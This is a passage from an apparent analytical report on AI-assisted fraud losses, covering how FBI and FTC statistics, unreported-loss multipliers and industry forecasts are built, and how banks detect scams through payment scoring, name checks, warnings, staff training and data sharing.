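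Banks and their suppliers have responded with "liveness" checks, such as asking the applicant to turn their head. Hong Kong police recommend the same test for suspicious video calls. This test is becoming less reliable because romance-baiting gangs already use face-swapping software in live video calls. A criminal can also feed a fake video straight into the app instead of showing it to the camera, so the liveness software also has to check where the video comes from.

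The amount stolen in the Hong Kong case was small. But a reliable way to pass selfie checks would also give gangs more accounts for receiving stolen money. Cheaper conversation can't provide those accounts.

### What the figures on impostors measure

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Nearly $1 billion of this went to scammers posing as businesses, up from $866 million in 2024. Among these, scammers posing as banks took the most. Another $920 million went to scammers posing as government agencies, up from $789 million. The total also includes romance scams, in which the scammer may not be imitating a real person.

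These figures don't measure how much of the money AI helped to steal. The FTC sorts reports by whom the scammer claimed to be, and has no field for the use of AI. Victims often couldn't fill one in, given how badly listeners detect AI voices in experiments. The figures also don't separate phone calls from other methods. Reports of government impostors rose by 40% in 2025, and the FTC attributes part of the increase to texts about unpaid road tolls.

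The growth rates don't clearly show an effect of AI either. Losses to impostors rose by nearly 20% in 2025, slightly less than their average yearly growth since 2020, while losses to all reported fraud rose by about 25%. If cloned voices had caused a surge in impersonation, impostor losses would probably have grown faster than other fraud losses. But AI may also have increased other kinds of fraud, and many victims never report their losses.

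Counts of deepfakes need even more caution. In June 2024, a Hong Kong legislator cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there in a year. The police, who had kept separate statistics since 2023, had recorded three cases. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reported no deepfake scams among the 11,565 technology crimes recorded from January to May 2026.

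Such counts can differ this much because they measure different things. Companies that sell identity checks typically count the attempts their own software flags, including failed attempts and false positives. Their totals can rise because they gain customers or use a more sensitive detector, and the companies have a commercial interest in the threat looking large. Police count only cases that someone reported and recognised as deepfakes, so they miss any voice clone the victim took for a real person. The FBI's separate category for complaints involving AI has the same weakness.

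## How much of the reported loss is due to AI

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online crime from people and businesses, began counting how many mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts total reported losses for the year at $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the reported losses, or 4.3%.

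The share of losses caused by AI could be much smaller or much larger than 4.3%, because people who file complaints may mention AI that made no difference or leave out AI that did.

### Losses by type of crime

| Type of crime | Reported loss | Loss in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
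| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Phishing | $216 million | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Advance-fee fraud | $156 million | $1.6 million | 1.1% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the losses that the FBI labels as AI-related. Romance scams make up only 2%, but the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a romance-baiting case that ends on a fake trading platform may count as investment fraud. The shares for individual crimes may also be slightly too low, because the FBI's full breakdown of AI-related losses adds up to about $799 million, which is $95 million less than its reported total. The FBI does not explain the difference in its report.

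The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported a lower total for 2025, $15.9 billion, in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress. The FTC counts fraud against consumers, online or not, while the FBI counts online crime and includes losses to businesses. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FBI passes complaints to the FTC's database. Both totals rose by about a quarter in 2025, but because they overlap, neither independently confirms the other.

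No official figure combines the separate counts of scam losses. In *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress, on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, that federal agencies do not share a definition of a scam. In 2025, the office recommended a common definition and a single national estimate, but the FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

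### How a complaint gets the AI label

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Nobody has to establish that the scammer used AI. Analysts review some complaints and add details, but they presumably rely mostly on the victim's account.

Victims can't report AI use they didn't notice, such as an LLM polishing a romance scammer's English or writing the code for a fake toll site.

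The label can also cover scams that didn't use AI. The FTC has sued companies for making false claims about how much money customers could earn with AI products. A man who put his savings into a fictitious "AI trading bot" would mention AI in his complaint, even if the scammer wrote every message by hand. Investment fraud makes up most of the AI-related losses, so cases like this could account for much of the $893 million, but the FBI does not publish a count of them. Other victims may wrongly guess that AI was used. In the scam-call study described earlier, listeners mistook more than half of the human callers for AI.

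Even when a scammer used AI, the AI may not have increased the loss. A fluent English speaker who asked an LLM to tidy up a message might have stolen just as much without it.

News coverage has often treated the label as more reliable than it is. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million in investment fraud as "confirmed" to be AI-assisted. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That figure would be a minimum for losses involving AI only if nearly every mention of AI were correct, and even then the losses caused by AI could be lower.

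The FBI makes a similar mistake. It argues in its report that the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment fraud shows that many victims do not realise AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would be the same if the other scammers had used no AI.

The FBI did not use the label before 2025, so its data can't show a trend yet. A rise in the figure in 2026 could mean that scammers are using AI more, or that victims have become quicker to suspect it.

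### Losses that would not have happened without AI

To measure AI's effect, one would compare what criminals took in a year with what they would have taken in the same year without AI. Suppose scams that use AI account for a share s of all losses, and AI multiplies the takings of those scams by R. Without AI they would have taken only 1/R as much, so the share of all losses due to AI is

s × (1 − 1/R).

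R covers every way AI can raise takings, including more targets, a higher conversion rate and larger payments. The table applies the formula to the FBI's total of $20.877 billion, using invented values for s and R.

| Share of losses from scams that use AI | AI raises takings by 5% | AI raises takings by 25% | AI doubles takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.1 billion |
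| 50% | $0.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 80% | $0.8 billion | $3.3 billion | $8.4 billion |

The FBI's $893 million is close to two of these results only by coincidence, because complaints give a poor estimate of s and no estimate of R.

Criminals could use AI widely in cryptocurrency investment fraud even if it caused only a small share of the losses. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this type of fraud in 2025, and the FBI attributes it largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If all of those gangs used LLMs, this fraud alone would put s at 35% or more. But if LLMs raised the gangs' takings by only 5%, AI would be responsible for about $340 million of the $7.2 billion.

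The size of the losses is a poor basis for estimating R. Complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700, mostly because a larger share of them concern investment fraud, where losses are large. Among investment complaints alone, those that mention AI average about $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all of them. AI may not explain even this proportionally smaller gap, since people who lose more have more reason to investigate what happened and describe it at length, and so may be more likely to mention AI.

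The gangs' financial records would provide better evidence. If police seized them from a compound where some teams adopted an LLM months before others, researchers could compare takings per worker before and after adoption. They could also check whether payments to a gang's known cryptocurrency addresses fell after an AI company closed the gang's accounts, though this would understate AI's effect if the gang quickly switched to another model.

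Researchers could also compare countries. If translation by LLMs increases fraud, losses should have risen faster in countries whose language few scammers spoke than in English-speaking countries. The comparison would require countries to define losses and collect data on them in the same way, and even agencies within the United States differ on both.

Experiments can measure part of R. In the German university study, AI personalisation raised the click rate by about 70% among comparable staff, but nobody lost money, so it is unclear how much more a real gang would have stolen. Scammers also compete for the same victims, so R measured within one gang would overstate AI's effect on total losses.

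### Other reasons for rising losses

Losses were growing quickly before scammers had good LLMs. The FBI's total rose 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. From 2022 to 2025, the total rose 27% a year. The earlier growth shows that losses can grow quickly for reasons other than AI. The slowdown does not rule out an effect of AI, since growth might have slowed further without it.

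Cryptocurrency helps to explain why losses are so high, but not why they grew so fast in 2025. It gives scammers a fast, irreversible way to receive large sums from abroad, and complaints that refer to it account for $11.4 billion, or 54% of all losses. But these losses rose by 22% that year, while all other losses rose by about 31%. The FBI's cryptocurrency label has the same weakness as its AI label, because it applies to any complaint that refers to virtual currency.

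Bank payments were the costliest payment method in the FTC's 2025 figures, ahead of cryptocurrency. Instant payments may have contributed, since they leave less time to stop a transfer, but the FTC's category is too broad to isolate them. The FBI has some evidence that speed matters. Criminals who take over a bank account sometimes send 50 or more payments to different accounts at once, which makes the money much harder to freeze.

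Scammers can reach victims cheaply through social media ads and messages. In the 2025 fiscal year, people reported losing over $2 billion to scams that began on social media, more than for any other contact method. The July update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) quotes FTC findings that these losses have grown eightfold since 2020. Total losses reported to the FTC grew about fivefold over the same period. On those figures, social media scams account for roughly a seventh of the total increase. The true share could be higher, because some reports do not name a contact method.

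Some of the growth may come from victims reporting more often. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025 and the average loss per complaint by 7%, so most of the increase in total reported losses came from the number of complaints. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that consumer watchdogs have seen people become more willing to report their losses. Only regular surveys of the whole population could distinguish an increase in reporting from an increase in fraud.

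Changes in how the FBI sorts complaints could also distort the trends for individual crimes. Phishing complaints fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, while reported phishing losses rose elevenfold, from $19 million to $216 million. This looks more like a change in which complaints the FBI counts as phishing than a sign that phishing became more lucrative, though that is also possible.

A few very large losses strongly affect the totals. The FTC says the rise since 2020 is "largely driven" by more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. AI could have contributed by making long, personal scams easier to run, but so could cryptocurrency, which makes such sums easier to send. Errors in large entries can also distort the totals. The FBI's state tables list $546 million in cryptocurrency losses for Oregon but only $193 million in losses of all kinds. At least one of these figures must be wrong,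 and the gap between them equals 40% of all losses labelled as AI-related.

Losses from government impersonation almost doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, yet complaints that mention AI account for less than 1% of the losses. Either victims rarely noticed the AI, or something else caused most of the increase. The FTC attributes part of the rise in its own reports to fake toll texts. These fit either explanation, because scammers built some of the fake sites with AI.

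These causes also overlap. Between 74% and 83% of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, depending on which of two inconsistent FBI tables is correct. Suppose a deepfake advertisement on Facebook persuades a woman to send $200,000 in cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform. If removing any one of the deepfake, Facebook or cryptocurrency would have prevented the loss, the whole loss is due to each of them. The shares due to each cause can therefore add up to more than 100%, so subtracting the shares due to cryptocurrency and social media from the total does not necessarily leave AI's share.

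### Estimates that include unreported losses

Most victims never report a scam, so all of these totals are too low. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025. It multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1 because a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey found that only 14% of fraud victims reported the crime to the authorities.

That survey was large, with 51,200 respondents, but it measured the share of victims who report, not the share of lost money that gets reported. The two can differ widely. Suppose ten people lose $50,000 each and 90 people lose $500 each, and that half of the first group and a tenth of the second report it. Then 14 of the 100 victims report, the same rate as in the survey, but their reports cover 47% of the money. The right multiplier would be 2.1 instead of 7.1, and the same calculation for 2025 would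 give about $45 billion.

In the original March edition, the Consumer Federation of America acknowledged that victims of larger scams may report more often. It still used a 14% reporting rate because it knew of no reliable national estimate of the share of dollar losses reported. It also called the result a minimum, which is hard to defend because its own sources include higher reporting rates. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. At that rate, the 2025 total would be $80 billion.

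Other reporting rates would give much higher totals. A former head of the IC3 estimated that it heard from only 10% to 12% of victims, which implies losses of $174 billion to $209 billion. People who go to the local police may never file a complaint with the FBI, so even an accurate survey could overstate the share of victims who report to the FBI. The lowest rate cited by the Consumer Federation of America, 2.6%, would put losses above $800 billion.

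The Consumer Federation of America also applies the multiplier to business email compromise, raising the estimated loss from $3 billion to $21.6 billion. But the 2017 survey asked individuals about fraud, and companies are unlikely to report at the same rate as people who lost $200 to a fake shop. A company that has just wired a large payment to a criminal has a strong reason to call the authorities, because a quick report may get the money frozen. Other companies may keep quiet to protect their reputation.

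Estimates by other methods also vary widely. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, surveyed 2,500 American adults in 2025 and put scam losses at $64.8 billion after capping extreme answers. The FTC estimated that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Unreported losses are probably several times the reported ones, but a figure like $148.2 billion is more precise than the evidence supports.

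The Consumer Federation of America also multiplies the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 to get $6.3 billion for AI-enabled crime. This estimate has all the faults of the AI label, and it also assumes that victims who didn't report scams would have mentioned AI as often as those who did. Its press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), said that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the $148.2 billion total already includes that amount.

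### The forecast of $40 billion by 2027

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The $40 billion includes losses not caused by AI, since the starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all online crime in 2023.

Losses have so far grown a little more slowly than Deloitte expected. To reach $40 billion in 2027, they would have to grow by about 34% a year from 2023, to roughly $22 billion in 2025. The FBI's total grew by 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion. It would now have to grow by 38% a year to reach Deloitte's figure. If it keeps growing at the 2025 rate, it will reach about $33 billion in 2027.

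The comparison works only with reported losses. With the Consumer Federation of America's multiplier, losses were about $89 billion in 2023, before Deloitte published its forecast. Even reported losses of exactly $40 billion in 2027 would be weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because losses grew faster than 34% a year between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT was unavailable for almost all of that period.

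## How banks and firms detect fraud

Loss figures leave out the money that banks stop before it reaches a criminal. Banks stop most of it with software that checks each payment just before the money leaves. This software is much better at stopping a thief with a stolen card than a scammer who has persuaded the customer to pay.

### One payment through a bank's checks

Suppose Helen has sent the gold fund £500 and now logs in to send £6,500. Her bank first checks that the person logging in is Helen. Its software compares her phone and location with those of earlier sessions, and may compare how she types and moves around the app. In the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that such software can find anomalies even when the login details are valid. Helen passes because she is using her own phone at home.

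The bank then gives the payment a risk score. A machine learning model, trained on past payments known to be honest or fraudulent, estimates the chance of a scam from details such as the amount, the payee and Helen's usual habits. £6,500 is a lot for her, but she has paid this account before and has not complained. Banks used to rely more on simple amount limits. In Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator, some firms described moving to scores that also depend on the type of scam and the customer's own risk.

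Helen's bank next checks the recipient. The name she typed matches the name on the account, because the gang opened it in the fund's name. The account's history would be more useful, since a mule account may take in money from several strangers and pass it on within minutes. But Helen's bank can't see that history unless the receiving bank shares it. Receiving banks have their own reasons to check it, and many of the 23 firms in the evaluation had strengthened their monitoring of incoming payments since 2023.

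If the score is high enough, the bank shows a warning, asks what the payment is for, or holds the money while an employee phones the customer. Firms told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to speak to customers directly to "break the spell" of a scam. "Daniel" may have prepared Helen for this call by telling her that banks dislike losing deposits and that she should say she is paying a builder.

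British banks also train branch staff to spot signs of a scam and call the police. In 2025, staff made 12,034 such calls and prevented losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 a call. In one case, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters, and returned to their branch after the roofers demanded another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers and were waiting outside in a van.

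Money is hard to recover once it has left the account. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund under British rules.

### Why a stolen card is easier to stop

British banks blocked 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through unauthorised fraud in 2025, or £1.68 billion. A thief with stolen card details has to pass for the customer, and usually has the wrong phone, delivery address or spending habits. The bank can also check a payment reliably by asking the cardholder, and decline it if she says she didn't make it.

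The same question is nearly useless in authorised fraud. If the bank asks Helen whether she is making this payment, she will truthfully say yes. The bank has to persuade her that she is wrong about the fund, when the scammer may have had weeks to convince her it is genuine.

Better technical checks also lead thieves to trick customers instead. One-time codes made stolen card numbers harder to use, and the average loss per case of remote purchase fraud with stolen card details fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases more than doubled in that time, to 3.2 million, and UK Finance reports that criminals commonly get past the codes by tricking customers into revealing them. AI helps criminals carry out this deception. In the first half of 2026, reported losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where victims are tricked into sending money themselves, rose by 22%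 while unauthorised losses fell by 2%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

### The arithmetic of false positives

Scams are rare among payments, so even an accurate system mostly flags honest people. Suppose 50 in every million payments are scams, and a system catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It stops 40 scams and delays about 1,000 honest payments, or 25 for each scam stopped. In general, the number of honest payments delayed per scam stopped is

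f × (1 − b)/(c × b),

where b is the share of payments that are scams, c is the share of scams the system catches and f is the share of honest payments it wrongly flags.

Fifty scams per million payments is a realistic rate for Britain. Frontier Economics counted about 39,600 scam payments a month in 2023 on Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system. Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments and two other systems, processed 11.5 billion payments across all three that year. That comes to 41 Faster Payments scams per million payments on the three systems, so the rate on Faster Payments alone must be higher.

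AI could make scams harder to recognise, increase their number, or both. The table shows the effect per million payments if the catch rate halves, the number of scams doubles, or both happen.

| | Scams | Stopped | Missed | Honest payments delayed | Delayed per scam stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Better-disguised scams | 50 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 50 |
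| Twice as many scams | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 60 | 1,000 | 25 |

When scams become more common but no harder to spot, losses double, but each alert is more likely to be right. Each hour of checking therefore stops more fraud, which gives the bank a good reason to hire more staff. When better disguise halves the catch rate, losses triple and each hour of checking stops half as much fraud, so the bank has less reason to hire. If a check takes 15 minutes, the staff time needed to stop one scam rises from 6.5 hours to nearly 13.

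The last row is the most worrying for a bank. The system still delays 25 legitimate payments for each scam it stops, but it now misses six times as many scams. A bank that judged its system by the quality of its alerts would not notice the change until victims complained. Frontier Economics cites data from a firm that represents victims, in which people took up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam.

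The bank could lower the score at which it flags a payment, which would catch more scams but delay more honest payments. In the example, if the bank had to flag 0.5% of honest payments to get back to an 80% catch rate, it would delay 5,000 customers to stop 40 scams, or 125 customers for each scam stopped.

These figures also assume that flagging a scam stops it. That is nearly true for a stolen card, but in an authorised scam the victim can read the warning and pay anyway. If half of the victims do, the bank stops 20 of the 40 scams it flags, and the ratio rises to 50. A more persuasive scammer therefore hurts the bank's results as much as a better-disguised one, even if the software works perfectly.

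### Scoring payments and sharing data

A bank sees only its own part of a chain of transfers, so several projects have tested pooling banks' data. Pay.UK gave past Faster Payments data from a group of banks to three technology companies, which each built their own machine learning models. Pay.UK's announcement, *Pay.UK’s Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud*, reports an average "uplift" in detection of 40%, with five false positives for every fraud.

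One of the companies, Featurespace, reported that it first caught 43% of the fraud that the banks' existing systems had missed, and later 56% using a generative AI model, with the same ratio of false positives, according to Business Weekly's *Featurespace and Pay.UK pilot takes scam-busting tech to new heights*. That is a large gain, since these were the frauds the banks found hard to detect.

Five false positives per fraud is a demanding standard. If 50 payments in a million are scams, a system that catches 40% of them can wrongly flag only about one honest payment in 10,000. But the models were tested on historic payments, so the £112 million is what they might have detected in a year, and the test did not include persuading customers not to pay. Featurespace's figures come from the company itself, which sells the product.

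The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England, found a smaller benefit. It simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million payments, with 2,000 money laundering schemes hidden among them. Banks working alone identified 44% of the criminals' accounts. When the payment system's operator also scored every account and shared the scores, the banks identified 49%, a 12% increase. The gain was larger for types of scheme missing from the training data, where detection rose from 33% to 41%. The number of flagged accounts was the same in each comparison, so catching more criminals also meant flagging fewer honest customers.

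The experiment also measured how quickly false positives rise when a system is set to catch more criminals. When the payment operator flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them were innocent. That share rose to 73% when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the criminals. Real banks would probably do worse, because criminal transfers made up 0.04% of the simulated payments, eight times the share of scams in the example above, and experts had designed the schemes from known patterns. The simulation also covered money laundering, so it is better evidence about finding mule accounts than about recognising a payment like Helen's.

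Data sharing is hard to organise, though it has produced some early results. Firms told Frontier Economics that it only becomes valuable once most of them take part, that small firms face high costs for little return, and that efforts to make it compulsory had stalled. Open Banking (2026), the body behind Britain's standards for connecting apps to bank accounts, reports that some banks are beginning to benefit from richer data. According to UK Finance, shared intelligence raised the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30% in a test with a large online platform. Detecting these adverts could stop a scam before the victim opens a banking app.

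The best evidence from live payments covers all these controls together. Frontier Economics compared April to December 2023 with the year from October 2024, when Britain began to require refunds for most victims. Seasonally adjusted scam losses on Faster Payments fell by about 21%, and losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%.

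Firms with an unusually bad record tend to improve anyway, so part of that gap may be chance. The evaluation also counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which leaves out many investment scams. It is good evidence that banks can reduce the quicker kinds of APP fraud, but weaker evidence about the kind of scam used on Helen. It also can't separate the effects of individual controls. One firm introduced new models, payment holds, clearer name checks and more warnings, and lost about half as much as it had forecast, but any one of the four could account for most of the difference.

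### Name checks, warnings and delays

Britain's name check, called Confirmation of Payee, now covers more than 99% of the firms that use Faster Payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. That figure doesn't show how much fraud the check prevents.

Loss figures suggest that checking the payee's name helps against scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else. These scams made up over half of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025, and the amount lost to them fell by at least a third. Losses to dishonest payees, whose names match the account, rose by 35% in 2025 alone. However, banks introduced other measures over the same years, and some criminals may have switched scams because the new ones paid better.

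Delaying a payment gives the customer time to think or talk to someone. This should help most against scams that depend on panic, such as a call from a supposed grandson in a police cell. Victims of romance-baiting have already had weeks to reflect, and the scammer can explain the delay away, so it should help them less. British law now gives banks more freedom to hold suspicious payments, but Frontier Economics had to exclude both this law and the name check from its evaluation, so it doesn't estimate how much fraud either prevents.

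Delays and warnings also try customers' patience. If a bank holds 1,000 honest payments, some will be deposits on houses or wages for a small firm's staff. The evaluation found that the extra friction fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or foreign accounts, and that use of Faster Payments kept growing. One provider's data suggested that extra approval screens made some customers abandon a payment, though its overall completion rate was stable. British customers have therefore tolerated the present level of checking, but flagging five times as many payments to keep up with better-disguised scams would try their patience much more.

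### Training staff to spot phishing

Firms also teach employees to recognise phishing. Many send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The most careful trial of this method, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), covered eight months of such emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system.

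The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups of nearly 4,000 each. Every employee received one fake email a month, and the researchers used ten different emails. In four of the groups, employees who clicked saw a training page. Each group's page was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and either plain text or an interactive exercise, with a different combination for each group. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

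Averaged across the ten emails, untrained staff clicked 13.8% of the time and trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, so training prevented about one click in eight. This helps, but an attacker may need only one click. If 20 employees each receive an average email from the trial and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 95% without training and 92% with it.

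The choice of email affected whether staff clicked far more than training did. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy, and training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation message. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. None of the emails used research on the individual recipient, so the trial doesn't show how well training would work against the AI-personalised emails in the German study.

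The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and staff completed the training in fewer than a quarter of visits. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish them may be more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues also found that staff who had recently taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had taken it many months before. This suggests the course has no benefit that fades over the year, but it doesn't rule out a small lasting benefit, because everyone in the comparison had taken the course.

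Earlier trials with control groups were no more encouraging. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues tested 14,000 employees of another organisation over 15 months. Among staff who got a training page after clicking, 801 clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in an equally large group who got none. The researchers suspect the training had side effects, such as a false sense of security. In a later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped slightly, and worked just as well when delayed until a less busy moment. Rewards for good performance added nothing. According to Ho and colleagues, trained staff in that study did no better than those who only received an email warning them of the consequences of further clicks, so the benefit may come from the reminder rather than the lesson.

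A firm would probably do better to make a single click less dangerous, for example with the call-back rule described earlier for unusual payments.

### Chatbots that waste scammers' time

Scam-baiting chatbots such as LURE, described earlier, can infiltrate chat-based scams, but this does not show that fewer people lose money. Whether wasting a scammer's time is worth the expense depends on how one values that time.

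ViKing, the automated caller from 2024, cost about $12 an hour to run. A phone decoy at that price would cost about five times as much as the scammer's labour, valued at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour. But the gang also loses the money the scammer would have stolen in that time. If a caller brings in $350 a day, the midpoint of the estimate for compound workers, each hour of a 14-hour shift is worth $25, and the decoy costs the defender about half what it costs the gang. Text decoys cost only cents, but each one takes up little of a scammer's time if the scammer is already handling 100 chats.

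Against an automated scammer, decoys are mainly useful for gathering evidence. A bank that learns a mule account's number from a decoy can block every payment to it, including payments from customers who would have ignored a warning. For a payee like Helen's gold fund, whose name matches the account and whose customers insist on paying, a decoy may provide the most convincing evidence a bank can get before anyone complains.

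### Where defenders still need people

Scoring payments and running text decoys are cheap to expand, as is LLM screening of email, because software does nearly all the work. An LLM can also write a warning about the particular scam a customer seems to be facing, and summarise a case before an investigator opens it.

The models still depend on investigators. In Project Hertha, models trained on confirmed cases found 39% of the criminals' accounts, while models that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%. In practice, investigators have to establish which past payments were scams, and keep doing so as scams change. Slow reporting by victims makes this harder, because a model can't learn from an investment scam that nobody has recognised yet.

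Phone calls to customers are the hardest part to automate safely. A bank could have an AI make them, which would remove most of the 6.5 hours of staff time per scam in the earlier example. But if customers regularly got AI calls from their bank, a scammer's automated call would seem normal. A customer as committed as Helen may also need a person with the time and authority to argue with her.

AI cannot shorten the delay, because the customer needs the time to reconsider. Better scoring can only reduce the number of people who wait unnecessarily. Halving the false positive rate in the example would cut the number of honest customers delayed in every million payments from 1,000 to 500.

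## What banks and firms spend on defence

When Helen's bank phones her about the £6,500 payment, it pays for the software that flagged the payment and the employee who makes the call. If she takes offence and moves her account elsewhere, the bank also loses her business. These are all defence costs, whereas a refund only moves Helen's loss to the bank.

A few large banks have disclosed what they spend on technology or cybersecurity, but most of that money protects computer systems from intruders. Figures for fraud prevention come mainly from surveys of executives, and a company that sells fraud detection runs the best-known one.

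### What the money pays for

Detection software is already common at American financial institutions. In July 2026 the trade publication PYMNTS surveyed 90 executives at American banks, credit unions and fintechs (financial technology companies). Its report, *Scams Get Personal*, found that 96% of the institutions used machine learning or other AI tools, and all of them used software that recognises a customer's device and behaviour. All of them also checked identity with security questions and personal details, up from 68% a year earlier.

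Staff costs rise when scams become harder to spot. In the earlier example, staff spend 6.5 hours checking for each scam they stop, which costs about $225 at the average American wage. Better-disguised scams would raise that to about $440. Investigating the scams that get through costs extra. Much of this work is still done by hand. In a 2025 survey of 507 American and Canadian executives, 44% of institutions relied mostly or entirely on manual processes, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Every Dollar Lost to Fraud Costs North America's Financial Institutions $5* (2025).

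Compliance spending is harder to separate from the rest. An investigator who traces a mule account may write one file for the bank, the police and the regulator, and the bank could reasonably count that time as either investigation or compliance.

Fraud checks also drive away honest customers. About 56% of the financial firms in the 2026 LexisNexis survey said their fraud controls had increased the number of customers who left (Randall, *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost*, 2026). More than half of American merchants said the same (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, *Retail and Ecommerce Companies Face More Than $5 in Costs*, 2026). These are percentages of firms, so a bank that lost ten customers counts as much as one that lost 10,000.

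The cost could still be large. The system in the earlier example delays 1,000 honest payments to stop 40 scams. If one in 200 of those customers left, and the bank lost $1,000 in profit on each, it would lose $5,000 in total, or $125 for each scam stopped, which is more than half the cost of the staff time. Banks' budgets don't include the customers' own losses, such as a house purchase that falls through because the deposit arrived late.

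### What large banks disclose

Bank of America, which gives the clearest figure, spends around $1 billion a year on cybersecurity, compared with $13 billion on all technology, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of America to Invest $4bn in Digital Transformation*. PWS's *Bank of America CEO is bullish on 2026 US economy* gives the bank's revenue for the last quarter of 2025 as $28.5 billion. If that quarter was typical, the bank spends about 11% of its revenue on technology and just under 1% on cybersecurity.

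JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has a technology budget of about $19.8 billion for 2026, according to its *Investor Reports*. That is about 11% of the $185.6 billion in revenue that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, reported in his latest shareholder letter, as Global Relay notes. The budget covers cloud computing, data and AI as well as security. If JPMorgan spent the same share of that budget on cybersecurity as Bank of America does, it would spend about $1.5 billion a year.

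Ian Stuart, the head of HSBC UK, told a parliamentary committee in May 2025 that cyber protection and IT infrastructure together were the "biggest expense in the business", according to City AM's *MPs grill Barclays on outages as HSBC raises cyber attack concerns*. BBC's *Cyber-attack threat keeps me awake at night, bank boss says* reports that HSBC was spending hundreds of millions of pounds on its IT systems, though only part of that spending would be for security.

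None of these sums is a fraud budget. Banks spend cybersecurity money mainly on keeping intruders out of their computers, while their fraud teams look for suspicious payments and accounts. The two overlap when a thief logs in with a stolen password. But cybersecurity would not have stopped Helen's payments, because she logged in herself.

Banks' budget categories also overlap, which makes totals unreliable. In a KPMG survey from early 2026, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 80% of bank executives included cyber and data security in their AI budgets. An AI tool that screens logins could therefore count as AI, technology or cybersecurity spending, and anyone who added the three budgets might count it three times.

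Banks can also strengthen their defences by reassigning existing staff, which doesn't show up as new spending. HSBC's chief information officer told staff around the start of December 2026 that the bank would redirect its technology teams towards defending it against cyberattacks, according to 董's *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times article. The bank pays the same salaries but gives up whatever those teams would otherwise have built.

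### Smaller banks, neobanks and small firms

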